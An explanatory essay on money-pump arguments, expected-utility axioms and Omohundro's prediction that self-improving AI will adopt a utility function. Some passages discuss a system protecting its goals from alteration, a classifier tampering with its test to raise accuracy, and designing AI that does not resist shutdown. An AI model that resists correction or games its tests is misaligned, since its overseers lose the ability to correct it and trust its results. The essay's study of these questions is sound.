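# Local patches or a full utility function: which is the cheaper repair for an exploited agent?

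## Exploitable preferences and two ways to repair them

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses between options according to its preferences, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Some patterns of preference make an agent exploitable, meaning that a trader who knows the pattern can offer it a series of trades, each acceptable to it, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences than it could have been. Such a series is called a money pump. An exploitable agent can repair itself with a local patch, which closes one exploit or one class of exploits and leaves the rest of the agent unchanged. It can also undergo full conversion, replacing its preferences with a single utility function that assigns a number to every outcome, and then choosing the option whose possible outcomes have the highest number on average. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro has predicted that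 self-improving AI systems will convert. Whether they have good reason to do so depends on which repair is cheaper.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay £1 to swap any of the three for one it prefers. It starts with A, and a trader makes it three offers.

| Swap | Gives up | Receives | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | £1 |
| 2 | C | B | £2 |
| 3 | B | A | £3 |

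The agent now holds what it began with and is £3 poorer. Its preferences haven't changed, so the trader can start again, and after six swaps the agent has lost £6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* uses the example of a stamp collector who pays 10 cents a swap, and lists two assumptions behind the result: the goods can be combined with money, and the agent will always pay some further sum for the next swap, however much it has already paid. An agent that stopped paying after £2 would violate the second assumption and refuse the third swap.

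Each preference in a cycle can have a good reason behind it, even if the cycle looks foolish when written as letters. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a newly hired academic with three possible contracts: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 and assistant professor at $6,000. The academic chooses the more prestigious post when the pay differs by $500, but the better-paid one when it differs by $1,000. The academic therefore prefers full to associate professor, associate to assistant, and assistant to full, so a dean who charges $20 a swap collects $60 a round.

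An agent is exploitable in this sense only if a trader can exploit it without relying on anything the agent does not know, since losing to a better-informed party need not reflect badly on one's preferences. The three-swap pump can fail under this condition, because an agent that knows all three offers in advance can reason backwards from the last one. At that point it would swap B for A, so accepting the second offer means finishing with A, £3 down. It prefers to finish with C, £1 down, so it accepts the first offer and refuses the second. It has then paid £1 for something it prefers to A, which is no loss by its own preferences.

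Gustafsson gets round this by putting the fee first. The agent holds A, and the trader makes three offers in turn: pay £1 to keep A, swap A for B at no charge, or swap A for C at no charge. Accepting any offer ends the dealings. The agent looks ahead and sees that it would take C at the last offer. At the second offer it is therefore choosing between B and C, and it would take B. At the first offer it is therefore choosing between B and A less £1. It prefers A less £1, so it pays £1 to keep what it already owned.

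### Preference, indifference and gaps

Decision theorists usually start from weak preference, which means that the agent finds X at least as good as Y. The agent strictly prefers X to Y, or simply "prefers" X to Y, if it finds X at least as good as Y but not Y at least as good as X. It is indifferent between them if it finds each at least as good as the other. It has a preferential gap between them if it finds neither at least as good as the other.

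Indifference and a gap are easy to confuse because in both cases the agent has no preference. A small improvement to one option distinguishes them. Someone indifferent between two £10 notes will prefer either one if a penny comes with it. But someone who cannot compare an apple with an orange may still have no preference when a penny is added to the apple. Gustafsson makes this insensitivity part of his definition of a gap because otherwise we could take an agent with no gaps and relabel all its indifference as gaps. The agent would be no more exploitable than before, so the distinction would have no practical content.

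Preferential gaps expose an agent to a weaker kind of money pump. Suppose an agent holds A and prefers it to A less £1, but has no preference between B and either of them. A trader offers B for A, and the agent may accept, since it does not prefer A. The trader then offers A less £1 for B, and again the agent may accept. If it makes both trades, it has lost £1 for nothing, though it could have refused either trade without going against its preferences. This money pump is called non-forcing because the agent's preferences permit every losing step but do not require them all. In a forcing pump, such as the one with the fee in front, they require every step.

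The difference also matters to the trader, because an agent that stops at B has made an ordinary exchange, and the trader may have given up something worth more than A. For this reason, Gustafsson thinks non-forcing pumps are implausible as ways to make money. He does construct a forcing pump against gaps, but it relies on further principles about how an agent should treat its own future choices. Several choice rules for agents with incomplete preferences are meant to block such pumps while leaving the gaps in place.

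### The four axioms and what they prove

The standard route from preferences to a utility function goes through a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and a sure outcome counts as a lottery with one prize. The theorem has four axioms:

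- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still prefers X after the same chance of getting some third thing instead is added to both.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better for it than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

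The agent in the £3 pump violates transitivity, and the agent with the apple and the orange violates completeness. Violations of independence are harder to see. In Gustafsson's example, a person prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, yet prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second choice only mixes a one-in-three chance of nothing into each option from the first, so independence requires the same preference in both choices. Someone violates continuity if they prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would accept no risk of death, however tiny, for the second bar. Many people feel that way about small rewards, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) replies that the same people will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death.

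Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u whose expected value ranks lotteries exactly as the agent does. For a lottery L that gives outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

In *From Axioms to Algorithms*, Li (2025) wrote out the theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

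The numbers in a utility function come from the agent's attitude to risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Suppose Cardiff gets 1 and Amsterdam gets 0. If the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok gets 0.75. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. Scores of 5, 4 and 1 would work equally well because they keep the same relative distances. Sorting options from best to worst does not fix those distances, so it is not enough to produce a utility function. For example, two prizes numbered 2 and 4 average 3, while two numbered 0 and 5 average 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps all four prizes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, above the first.

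Money pumps support some of the four axioms of expected utility better than others. Gustafsson constructs pumps against agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, though each pump relies on its own assumptions. For violations of continuity, he finds only a near-pump, in which the agent pays a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small improvement in its chances. Because that agent gets something for its money, the threat of a sure loss is not enough by itself to require an agent to maximize expected utility.

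### Acting as if, and actually computing

The theorem establishes that a suitable utility function exists, but not that the agent stores one. Consider two programs that trade in A, B and C. One stores the list "A, then B, then C" and always moves up the list when it can. The other stores the numbers 1, 0.75 and 0 and picks the option with the larger number. They behave identically when offered swaps between guaranteed outcomes, and an observer could describe both as maximizing utility, although only the second contains a utility function.

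An as-if maximizer is an agent whose choices can be described as maximizing expected utility, whatever happens inside it. Expected utility theory in its usual form requires nothing more. *Decision Theory*, an article on Encyclopedia.com, says that rational agents "merely act as if" they maximize and need not have the concept of expected utility. Philosophers disagree about whether a person's utility function corresponds to something real, such as strength of desire, or is only a convenient way to write preferences down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out both positions. Philosophers also disagree about what a preference is. If it is just a disposition to choose, then an agent that has to choose will have complete preferences, because it will choose something. If it is a judgment that one thing is better than another, an agent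 can choose an option and still have incomplete preferences.

An agent can have complete preferences without storing them all. Gustafsson compares such an agent to a calculator, which works out each sum when someone enters the numbers rather than storing a table of sums.

A fully converted agent has an explicit utility function and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. A patched agent doesn't adopt such a function, although after enough patches it might choose as if it had one.

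### Both repairs on the £3 pump

The simplest patch reverses one comparison, so that the agent prefers A to C, and keeps its other two preferences. If the agent holds A, it turns down C, and the trader has nothing else to offer it. If it starts with C, it pays £1 for B and another £1 for A, then stops trading because it prefers A to both alternatives.

Deleting the comparison is less safe than reversing it. If the agent merely drops its preference for C over A and leaves a gap, it may still trade A for C at no charge. It will then pay £1 to trade C for B and another £1 to trade B for A, so it ends up with A again but £2 poorer. The patch has turned a forcing money pump into a non-forcing one, in which the agent's preferences permit the first trade but don't require it.

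A patch can also add a rule and leave every preference as it was. For example, the agent could refuse to buy back anything it has given up. It would swap A for C and C for B, refuse the third trade, and end with B, £2 down. The rule caps the loss but doesn't prevent it, since the agent prefers A to B and had A for nothing. Resolute choice prevents the loss by having the agent plan at the start to keep A and stick to that plan when the trader offers C. Gustafsson objects that if the agent still prefers C at that point, it is choosing against its own preference, and if it changes its preference to fit the plan, it has in effect admitted that its old preferences were at fault. This is a serious problem for resolute choice as a defence of cyclic preferences, but the admission matters little to an agent that only wants to stop losing money, because it was already looking for a repair.

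Converting the agent to a full utility function requires it to give up at least one preference. No three numbers can match the original preferences, since u(A) would have to be larger than u(B), u(B) larger than u(C), and u(C) larger than u(A). Suppose the agent gives up the same preference as before and assigns 1 to A, 0.75 to B and 0 to C. It must also assign utility to money, so let each pound be worth 0.01. The agent will now pay up to £25 to move from B to A and up to £75 to move from C to B, but it won't pay anything to swap A for C. If offered a coin toss between A and C in exchange for B, it declines, because the toss is worth 0.5. The patched agent can't decide on that offer until it forms a further preference, whereas the converted agent's utilities already determine its choice for this and every other gamble over the three goods.

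### What counts as cheaper

A comparison of the two repairs has to account for the resources each one takes, the number of exploits it closes, the losses from exploits it leaves open, and what the agent gives up, judged by its present preferences.

The patch seems to take less work in this example, since it only requires reversing one comparison. Converting to a full utility function required a number for each good, an exchange rate with money, and a judgment about how B compares with gambles between A and C. A real agent also has far more than three goods to deal with.

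Converting to a full utility function can close more exploits than a local patch. If the same agent also has a cycle among D, E and F, the patch on A and C leaves that cycle in place, whereas assigning every option a numerical utility rules out all cycles. Gustafsson argues that an agent that conforms to expected utility theory and uses foresight avoids exploitation even when the series of offers is infinite.

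How much the open exploits cost depends on what traders do with them. Gustafsson lengthens the pump with the upfront fee so that an agent pays over $1 million for something it could have kept for free, provided that small differences in money do not change its preferences. He does not assume that anyone is likely to meet such a pump, and he does not need to, since he is asking whether the preferences are rational. But the likelihood matters a great deal to an agent counting costs, because it loses nothing by leaving open an exploit that no trader finds and ordinary events never set off.

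The remaining item is the easiest to overlook because it is not monetary. The agent in the example now prefers C to A. After either repair, it will keep A even when it could swap it for C for free, which is a loss by its present preferences each time the choice comes up. It can choose which of the three preferences to sacrifice, and would presumably choose the one it holds most weakly, but the pump does not reveal which one that is. Converting to a full utility function creates another problem if the agent's preferences have gaps. An agent that cannot compare an apple with an orange must give each a number. If the numbers differ, it now has a preference it did not have before, and if they are equal, adding a penny to either side will decide the choice.

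## Omohundro's argument that self-improving systems will adopt a utility function

Steve Omohundro predicted in papers and talks in 2007 and 2008, and again in 2013, that self-improving systems will adopt a utility function. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) argues that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture from von Neumann's work on economics. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) adds that such systems will represent their goals as utility functions. By a self-improving system, Omohundro means one that has a model of its own program and hardware and can reason about and make changes to them. His argument covers any starting design, including neural networks, theorem provers and evolutionary algorithms.

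The argument has four steps:

1. Competitors and natural selection remove only the faults that something is exploiting now.
2. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself considers every fault it might ever have.
3. A utility function rules out circular preferences by construction, and it costs little to represent.
4. The system therefore adopts a utility function and maximizes its expected value.

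### Faults that nobody has exploited yet

Von Neumann and his successors began with axioms. Omohundro thought it hard to argue that an AI system with a complicated history would obey any particular set of axioms, so he asked what an agent loses by violating them. He uses the word "vulnerability" for anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit by the agent's own standards. This covers more than money pumps, because it does not require a trader. *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) describes someone who prefers being in San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and who therefore drives in circles, wasting time and fuel.

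In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk from March 2008, Omohundro (2009) also describes a male bird that mistook its reflection in his car's shiny bumper for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. If birds had evolved among such bumpers, the males that ignored them would have left more offspring and the fault would have died out. Markets have a similar effect on people and firms, since a bookmaker who spots an inconsistency can make money by exploiting it. But a bookmaker can only exploit the inconsistencies he has found. Omohundro says that a self-improving system will consider "all possible vulnerabilities", including those that no competitor has noticed.

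Known faults can persist even under fierce competition. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, gives the example of company boards that decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director's preferences can be consistent, yet the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Bales infers that such cycles rarely do serious harm in practice, or that majority voting has benefits that outweigh the harm. The example also bears on self-inspection, because a board can foresee the cycle and could change its voting rule. The analogy is imperfect because directors with different interests may never agree on a single utility function, whereas a computer program need not have such divisions. Some programs might have them, however, and Omohundro remarks that irrationality in a whole system often comes from a conflict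 between parts that are each rational.

### The claim that a utility function is cheap

Omohundro made the claim about cost at the Foresight Vision Weekend, a meeting on future technologies, in November 2007. There is "little cost", Omohundro said, to using a utility function instead of some other computational representation, and doing so eliminates any possibility of circular preferences. (The transcript has him representing "beliefs" in this way, but the context shows that he meant preferences.)

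An agent with 1,000 options to rank can use a utility function, which takes 1,000 numbers, or a table that records a preference for every pair, which takes 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 entries. In the table, the three entries that compare any three options can form a cycle. There are 166,167,000 ways to pick three options from 1,000, and if the agent filled in its table by tossing coins, about a quarter of those trios, or 41.5 million, would be cycles. Real agents don't form their preferences by tossing coins, but an agent with any such table still has to check it for cycles, which a utility function can't produce whatever its numbers are.

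However, a ranked list of the 1,000 options would rule out cycles just as well. A utility function also ranks gambles over those options. Avoiding circular preferences is therefore a reason to rank options, but Omohundro needs a separate argument to get from a ranking to expected utility. His claim also concerns only how preferences are represented. An agent still has to work out which numbers to store and then use them to make choices. In *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, Omohundro (2013) accepts that exact maximization takes too much computation in most environments.

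Omohundro made his most important qualification in the 2008 talk, where he said that a self-improving system will have an incentive to eliminate all its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". He had made a similar point at the Foresight meeting: a system must weigh the resources a change would take against the chance that it turns out well or badly. By this reasoning, if a fault will lose the system £2 on average over its lifetime and removing it costs £3, the system should leave it alone.

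Omohundro's conclusion depends on removing every fault, because he describes rational economic behaviour as the limit that a system reaches when it has eliminated all its irrationalities. A system that keeps the faults not worth removing will stop short of that limit, and there may be no utility function that describes its choices. Omohundro (2013) gives a partial answer in *Rational agents have universal drives*. He expects systems to become more rational as they acquire resources, and calls rational systems "a kind of attracting surface" for systems that improve themselves. More resources do make a given repair easier to make, but it still isn't worth making if the fault would never have caused a loss.

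Most of the argument compares an agent that repairs itself with one that does not. Omohundro compares full conversion with an alternative only when he claims that a utility function takes few resources to represent, and that alternative is another way of encoding all the agent's preferences, not a patch on one of them. In the Summit talk, he describes a system that becomes more rational as it eliminates the vulnerabilities it discovers. An agent that applied one local patch after another would also fit that description. None of his talks estimates the resources either repair would take. Bales does weigh the drawbacks of avoiding exploitation against the benefits, and concludes that the drawbacks of complete immunity probably outweigh its benefits, but gives no figures either.

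Omohundro also has a reason, unrelated to exploits, for expecting an explicit utility function. Programmers may leave a system's goals implicit in an algorithm. If the system expects later versions of itself to make further changes, it has a reason to state its goals clearly, so that none of those changes alters them by accident. His example is an agent that loves books and, after a mutation or a suggestion from an arsonist, ends up burning them. This is a good reason for an agent to write its preferences down, but it could write them as a list of comparisons, with the gaps marked, and guard that list as carefully as it would guard a utility function.

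### Completeness and continuity

Omohundro's derivation of expected utility is in an appendix to the 2007 paper. Smith (2008), in *Utility, social utility, democracy, and altruistic and moral behavior from unexploitability*, summarizes it in two stages. The first is the familiar money pump argument against circular preferences.

The other stage concerns gambles. Suppose an agent values A at £10 and B at nothing, but values a coin toss between them at £6 instead of £5. A bookmaker sells it the toss for £6, then buys back whatever it wins, paying £10 for A or nothing for B. The agent gains £4 if it wins A and loses £6 if it wins B, so it loses £1 a round on average. After 1,000 rounds, it has probably lost about £1,000. Smith concludes that an agent can avoid this only by valuing every gamble at the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

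The bookmaker's scheme requires an agent that already has a value for A, for B and for every gamble between them, so the agent's preferences must be complete from the start. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that this assumption of completeness is the main flaw in the derivation. Thornley says Omohundro overlooked it, and so assumed that preferences without cycles are transitive and that transitive preferences put all options in a single order. Smith's summary also treats "transitive" and "acyclic" as the same thing.

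An agent can have no circular preferences even though no utility function represents it. For example, an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but has a preferential gap between X and Z, violates transitivity without having a cycle. An agent can also satisfy transitivity and still have preferences that don't fit a single order. Suppose it prefers A to A less £1 and has a preferential gap between B and each of them. B cannot be level with both, and any other position for B would give the agent a preference it does not have.

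At the Foresight meeting, Omohundro briefly defended completeness, the theorem's requirement that an agent be able to compare all outcomes. He called it reasonable because the agent may face a choice between any two of them: "It has to make a choice!" But an agent that has to choose can pick an apple over an orange and still have a preferential gap between them. Thornley adds that an agent with such gaps can follow a choice rule that protects it from money pumps without filling the gaps.

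Bales is more optimistic than Thornley and suspects that an exploitation argument for completeness succeeds. They differ partly because they ask different questions. Bales wants a model that predicts what an advanced system will do, so the system only needs to behave as if it maximized expected utility. Thornley asks whether the system will actually make its decisions that way.

Thornley also complains that the derivation overlooks continuity. Omohundro presented his treatment of gambles as a simpler version of an argument that the economist Jerry Green published in 1987. But Green assumed all of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms except independence, so his argument cannot establish continuity.

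Later work has not filled this gap, since Gustafsson found only a near-pump against agents that violate continuity. Bales doubts that an advanced system would need to avoid even that. For example, a system designed to promote wellbeing might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. It would then pay a fixed sum to reduce the risk of such suffering, however small the risk already was. A swindler might try to exploit this by promising infinite value in return for £100. But the system would have to consider whether the swindler was lying and whether spending the £100 elsewhere would give it a better chance of infinite value, and it would probably turn the offer down. Bales also notes that mathematicians have formal models of agents that do without continuity, so a weaker version of Omohundro's prediction could hold without it. Such a model puts fewer constraints on an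 agent's preferences, so it may be less useful for predicting what the agent will do.

### What a money-pump theorem can prove

Thornley went further and claimed that there are no "coherence theorems", by which he meant theorems showing that an agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to choose a course that is worse for it than another it could have taken. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, connects axioms with a utility function and contains nothing about losses. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people can and do prove theorems about money pumps, and wrote one out.

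Let p(X, Y) be the price an agent will pay to move from situation X to situation Y, with a negative price meaning that someone would have to pay the agent to move. Assume that there is no money pump, in the sense that the prices along any route that ends where it began never add up to more than zero. Then

if p(X, Y) > 0 and p(Y, Z) > 0, then p(Z, X) < 0.

If p(Z, X) were zero or more, the prices for going from X to Y to Z and back to X would add up to more than zero, which the assumption rules out. For example, an agent that will pay £2 to go from X to Y and £3 to go from Y to Z must demand at least £5 to go from Z back to X.

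Shah acknowledged that the theorem assumes the agent has a price for every move, which is a form of completeness, and that these prices do not change over time. One might also question the assumption that there is no money pump, since an agent may never meet anyone who would run one on it. The theorem also does not involve gambles, so it cannot establish independence or continuity, both of which expected utility requires. Thornley accepted that Shah had proved a theorem but replied that it rules out only cycles.

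Shah in turn agreed that no coherence theorem exists in Thornley's sense of the term, though he thought the definition was odd. He argued that readers should not expect an ordinary English description of a theorem to include every assumption. By the end, the two agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether earlier writers on AI had made a serious error or had only left out some details.

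Either repair can meet the condition of Shah's theorem, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one. An agent can adopt a utility function and derive all its prices from that. It can also make a series of local patches, looking for routes whose prices add up to more than zero and lowering one price on each, until no such routes are left.

### Whether a system would choose to convert

Even if the mathematics showed that every agent without a utility function is exploitable, it would not follow that such an agent will acquire one. *AI prediction case study 5* argues that the theorem behind Omohundro's argument shows that some agents will predictably lose assets in certain circumstances, which does not directly imply that an AI system will be driven to become an expected utility maximizer. The system also needs a motive to change and the ability to see what the change should be.

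Omohundro's account of motives creates a difficulty for his argument that self-improving systems will adopt a utility function. He argues that a rational system will protect its utility function from alteration, because a future version with different goals would act against its current ones. In the Foresight talk, he compares this to someone deciding whether to try crack cocaine. That person might be blissful as an addict but does not want to become one. A system that has not yet adopted a utility function has none to protect, but it does have preferences, and adopting one changes some of them. For example, an agent that prefers C to A may have to create a version of itself that turns C down.

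The same reasoning gives the system some reason to prefer the repair that changes its preferences least. If its only fault is one cycle, this may not favor either repair, because a local patch and conversion to a full utility function can both give up the same single preference. If the system also has preferential gaps, conversion has to fill all of them, which patching the cycle doesn't require.

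Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that most AI systems capable of self-improvement will try to avoid it. In his view, they have reasons to fear improved versions of themselves, similar to the reasons people have to fear AI systems more capable than themselves. The exceptions may include systems that cannot recognize the danger and systems that have solved the alignment problem, that of making a new system pursue the goals its maker intends. The argument is strongest against the complete redesign that Omohundro expects in his 2013 work, because a system could fear a more capable successor and still be willing to reverse one troublesome preference.

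A system could also acquire a utility function without modifying itself. Bales is unsure that advanced systems will modify themselves to avoid exploitation, and looks instead at human developers, competition between systems, and the use of AI in training other AI. Omohundro's 2013 work also discusses designers, with the example of Iron Dome, the Israeli missile-defence system. It uses two $50,000 interceptors to stop a rocket that may have cost a few hundred dollars and may be heading for an empty field. Its designers have to weigh the expected harm from each rocket against the cost of stopping it, which gives them a strong reason to build in a utility function. This supports including a utility function from the start, but doesn't show what an agent built without one would do.

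In *Let's talk about “Convergent Rationality”* (2019), the AI researcher David Krueger objects that such an agent may not be rational enough to begin looking for faults in its preferences. Krueger considers a program that learns to sort examples into categories and is scored on accuracy. Some examples are ambiguous, so better predictions alone will not usually get it to 100%. It could get there by tampering with the test so that every example belonged to one category. A system that really pursued accuracy would do so if it had the chance, but in Krueger's experience ordinary learning programs do not seem to try. They improve at the task without becoming agents that look for every possible way to raise their scores, and they would have no reason to search their own preferences for faults.

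Krueger compares the possible barrier to one in the mathematics of infinite numbers. Repeatedly adding 1 to a whole number never produces ω, the first number after all the whole numbers, and adding 1 gives ω + 1 only if you start at ω. Similarly, there may be levels of rationality that self-improvement can approach but not cross. Krueger suspects this but does not prove it, and thinks that random changes combined with selection might take a system past a barrier it could not cross by its own efforts.

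One reader of Krueger's post replied with the example of an agent that is rational except that its programmers have made it permanently certain that 51 is prime. If it builds a successor, it has no reason to install the same certainty, because it expects any competent reasoner to discover for itself that 51 is prime. The successor then finds that 51 is 3 × 17, and so avoids a fault that the original agent could never have seen. The example works because the fault is a false belief, and the agent doesn't care whether its successor shares it. But an agent that prefers C to A does care which of the two its successor will choose, so it has a reason to pass that preference on, even if the preference is part of a cycle.

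## Choice rules that protect agents with incomplete preferences

An agent can keep its preferential gaps and still protect itself by adopting a rule about which trades to make. This is the strongest case for local patching, because one rule can block every exploit that depends on gaps, however many gaps the agent has. The proposed rules differ in which losses they prevent and how much the agent must know about future offers.

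Much of the recent work on these rules comes from AI safety. Thornley hopes to build AI systems with preferential gaps between earlier and later shutdown, so that they have no reason to resist being switched off. The plan could fail if such systems were easy to exploit, or if they could avoid exploitation only by filling the gaps.

### The single-souring pump

Suppose a graduate holds an offer of a job as an accountant (A) and has a preferential gap between it and a job as a musician (B). She prefers A to the same job at £1 a year less (A−), but she has no preference between B and A− either. A recruiter tells her in advance that he will make two offers:

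1. She can keep A or swap it for B.
2. If she has swapped, she can keep B or swap it for A−.

This is the single-souring pump, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997. It is the non-forcing pump described earlier, except that the graduate now knows both offers in advance. At the first offer, she sees that swapping will lead to B or A−. She prefers A to A− but not to B, so she may swap. If she tosses a coin at each offer, she has a one-in-four chance of finishing with A−, which would leave her £1 a year worse off than if she had kept A.

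Thornley's rule prevents this by forbidding an agent to choose anything it considers strictly worse than an option it has already turned down. The graduate turned down A when she swapped, so she can't take A− and must keep B. Gustafsson objects that resolute choice protects an agent with cyclic preferences only by making it choose against one of them. Thornley's rule answers this objection because the graduate has no preference between B and A− for the rule to override.

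Thornley also proved that the rule never requires an agent to act against a strict preference. Suppose the agent turns down X, then has to choose between Y and Z, and prefers Y to Z. The rule would force the agent to act against that preference if it excluded Y and left only Z. But the rule excludes Y only if the agent prefers X to Y, in which case the agent must also prefer X to Z. Both remaining options are then worse than X, and an agent that foresaw this would have taken X. The same reasoning works for longer series of choices, because anything the agent prefers to a permitted option is also permitted.

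The proof assumes that:

- the agent's strict preferences are transitive;
- it knows in advance which trades will be available;
- it can predict its later choices and take them into account.

If an agent's preferences are not transitive, the rule can conflict with them. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z but has a preferential gap between X and Z. It may turn down X, because Z is not worse than X. The rule then excludes Y and leaves Z, although the agent prefers Y to Z.

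Thornley defends the other two assumptions by arguing that if an agent doesn't know what is coming, or can't reason about it, we can blame its losses on that rather than on its preferences. This is a fair reply to the charge that preference gaps are irrational, but it is less help to an agent that only wants to avoid losses, since the loss is the same whatever caused it.

### Gains that a cautious rule misses

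The AI researcher John Wentworth had proposed a simpler rule, that an agent should trade only for something strictly better than what it has. He pictured an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto over every trade.

In an example of Thornley's, an agent cares about love and money but has no exact exchange rate between them. Job A scores 0 for love and 10 for money, the same job with slightly better pay (A+) scores 0 and 11, and job B scores 10 and 0. One subagent multiplies love by 0.4 and money by 0.6, and the other does the reverse.

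| Job | First subagent (love 0.4, money 0.6) | Second subagent (love 0.6, money 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 |
| A+ | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| B | 4 | 6 |

Both subagents prefer A+ to A, but they disagree about B, so no single utility function can represent the agent's preferences.

Wentworth's rule protects the agent in the single-souring pump, because the first subagent vetoes the swap of A for B. But in the single-sweetening pump, where the recruiter offers B for A and then A+ for B, the same veto leaves the agent with A when it could have had A+. The first subagent refuses the first swap because its score would fall from 6 to 4.

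Thornley's original rule doesn't prevent this either. The agent hasn't turned anything down when it makes its first choice, so it may keep A. Thornley gave a broader rule, the Caprice Rule, in reply to *Why Not Subagents?* by Wentworth and David Lorell. The rule forbids a series of trades if another available series would lead to a result that is at least as good by all of the agent's utility functions and better by at least one. The agent can choose arbitrarily among the remaining series. In the single-sweetening pump, the rule excludes keeping A, so the agent swaps A for B and then either keeps B or takes A+. In the single-souring pump, it excludes finishing with A−.

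Wentworth objected that real agents seldom know which trades they will be offered. Thornley replied that an agent can treat an uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent will be offered A+, and it would accept the offer 20% of the time. Swapping A for B then gives a 10% chance of A+ and a 90% chance of B. The first subagent values this lottery at 4.26 and A at 6, so it prefers to keep A. The second values the lottery at 5.84 and A at 4, so it prefers to swap. Because they disagree, the agent can swap or refuse without breaking the rule.

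### Petersen's rule for whole plans

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proved more general results for a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM). DSM extends a rule for single choices that Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015) illustrated with exam scores. In Bradley's example, a teacher has only a range of scores for each student in each subject, and ranks one student above another in a subject only if their ranges don't overlap.

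| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

Ann ranks above Bob, because she is better at maths and their English ranges overlap. Bob and Carol rank equally, because each is better at one subject. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, so the teacher can't compare them. If the teacher has to pick one student and excludes only those who rank below someone else, Ann and Carol remain. Bradley's rule, Strong Maximality, also excludes anyone who ranks equally with an excluded student, and repeats this until there is nobody else to exclude. It excludes Bob because he ranks below Ann, then Carol because she ranks equally with Bob, which leaves only Ann.

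This rule does not need transitive preferences. Bradley proved that it leaves the agent at least one option to choose from any finite set if the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent, meaning that no cycle of "at least as good as" comparisons contains a strict preference.

DSM applies Strong Maximality to plans for the whole series of offers. At each step, the agent finds the plans that Strong Maximality allows from there on, and picks any that is not strictly worse than a plan available earlier. At the second offer in the single-souring pump, Strong Maximality allows both B and A−, but DSM rules out A− because the agent could have kept A. DSM also works for an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z but can't compare X with Z. Strong Maximality excludes Y because the agent prefers X to it, and Z because the agent prefers Y to it, so the agent takes X at the start.

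Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if no forcing pump can exploit it and it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Forcing pumps turn out to be easy to avoid when no chance is involved. An agent with Suzumura consistent preferences is safe from them even if it uses ordinary Strong Maximality and never looks beyond the current offer. Non-forcing pumps require planning, and Petersen considers three ways to plan:

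- A naive agent follows whichever plan looks best at each step, without asking whether it will keep to it. DSM protects it under certainty. DSM also protects it under uncertainty, provided that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
- A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and works backwards from them. Strong Maximality alone does not always protect it, but DSM does, and under uncertainty it does so without that proviso.
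- A resolute agent picks a plan and keeps to it, so it never carries out a plan that was worse than another at the start.

The proviso matters because a trader might predict what the agent will do later and choose offers to exploit it. Of the naive and sophisticated agents, only the sophisticated one has a guarantee against such a trader. The results hold for series of any finite length, though Petersen assumes throughout that the agent has exact probabilities.

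### Offers the agent did not expect

An unexpected offer can leave an agent with no option that Thornley's rule permits. Suppose the graduate swaps A for B, expecting no further offers. The orchestra then closes, and her only options are the accountant's job at £1 less than A or at £2 less. Because she turned down A, the rule excludes both. The proof relies on foresight to guarantee that at least one option remains, and she didn't foresee these offers.

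The rule therefore needs a fallback. The agent can first find the options still available that are not worse than any other, then use the rule to choose among them. If the rule excludes them all, the agent ignores it. The graduate takes the job at £1 less, as she would if she had complete preferences and had made the same swap. Petersen discusses a similar case, in which new options appear after the agent has started and none of the options still available is among the best in the enlarged series. The agent still has to pick one, and Petersen attributes the bad result to its circumstances, not its preferences.

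An agent can also miss a gain through ignorance. The graduate might keep A because she doesn't know that swapping it for B would have led to an offer of A+. Petersen points out that someone indifferent between A and B could make the same mistake. Thornley adds that such losses give an agent no reason to fill the gaps in its preferences. The Caprice Rule protects an agent that foresees the better offer, and one that doesn't foresee it never learns that it missed anything.

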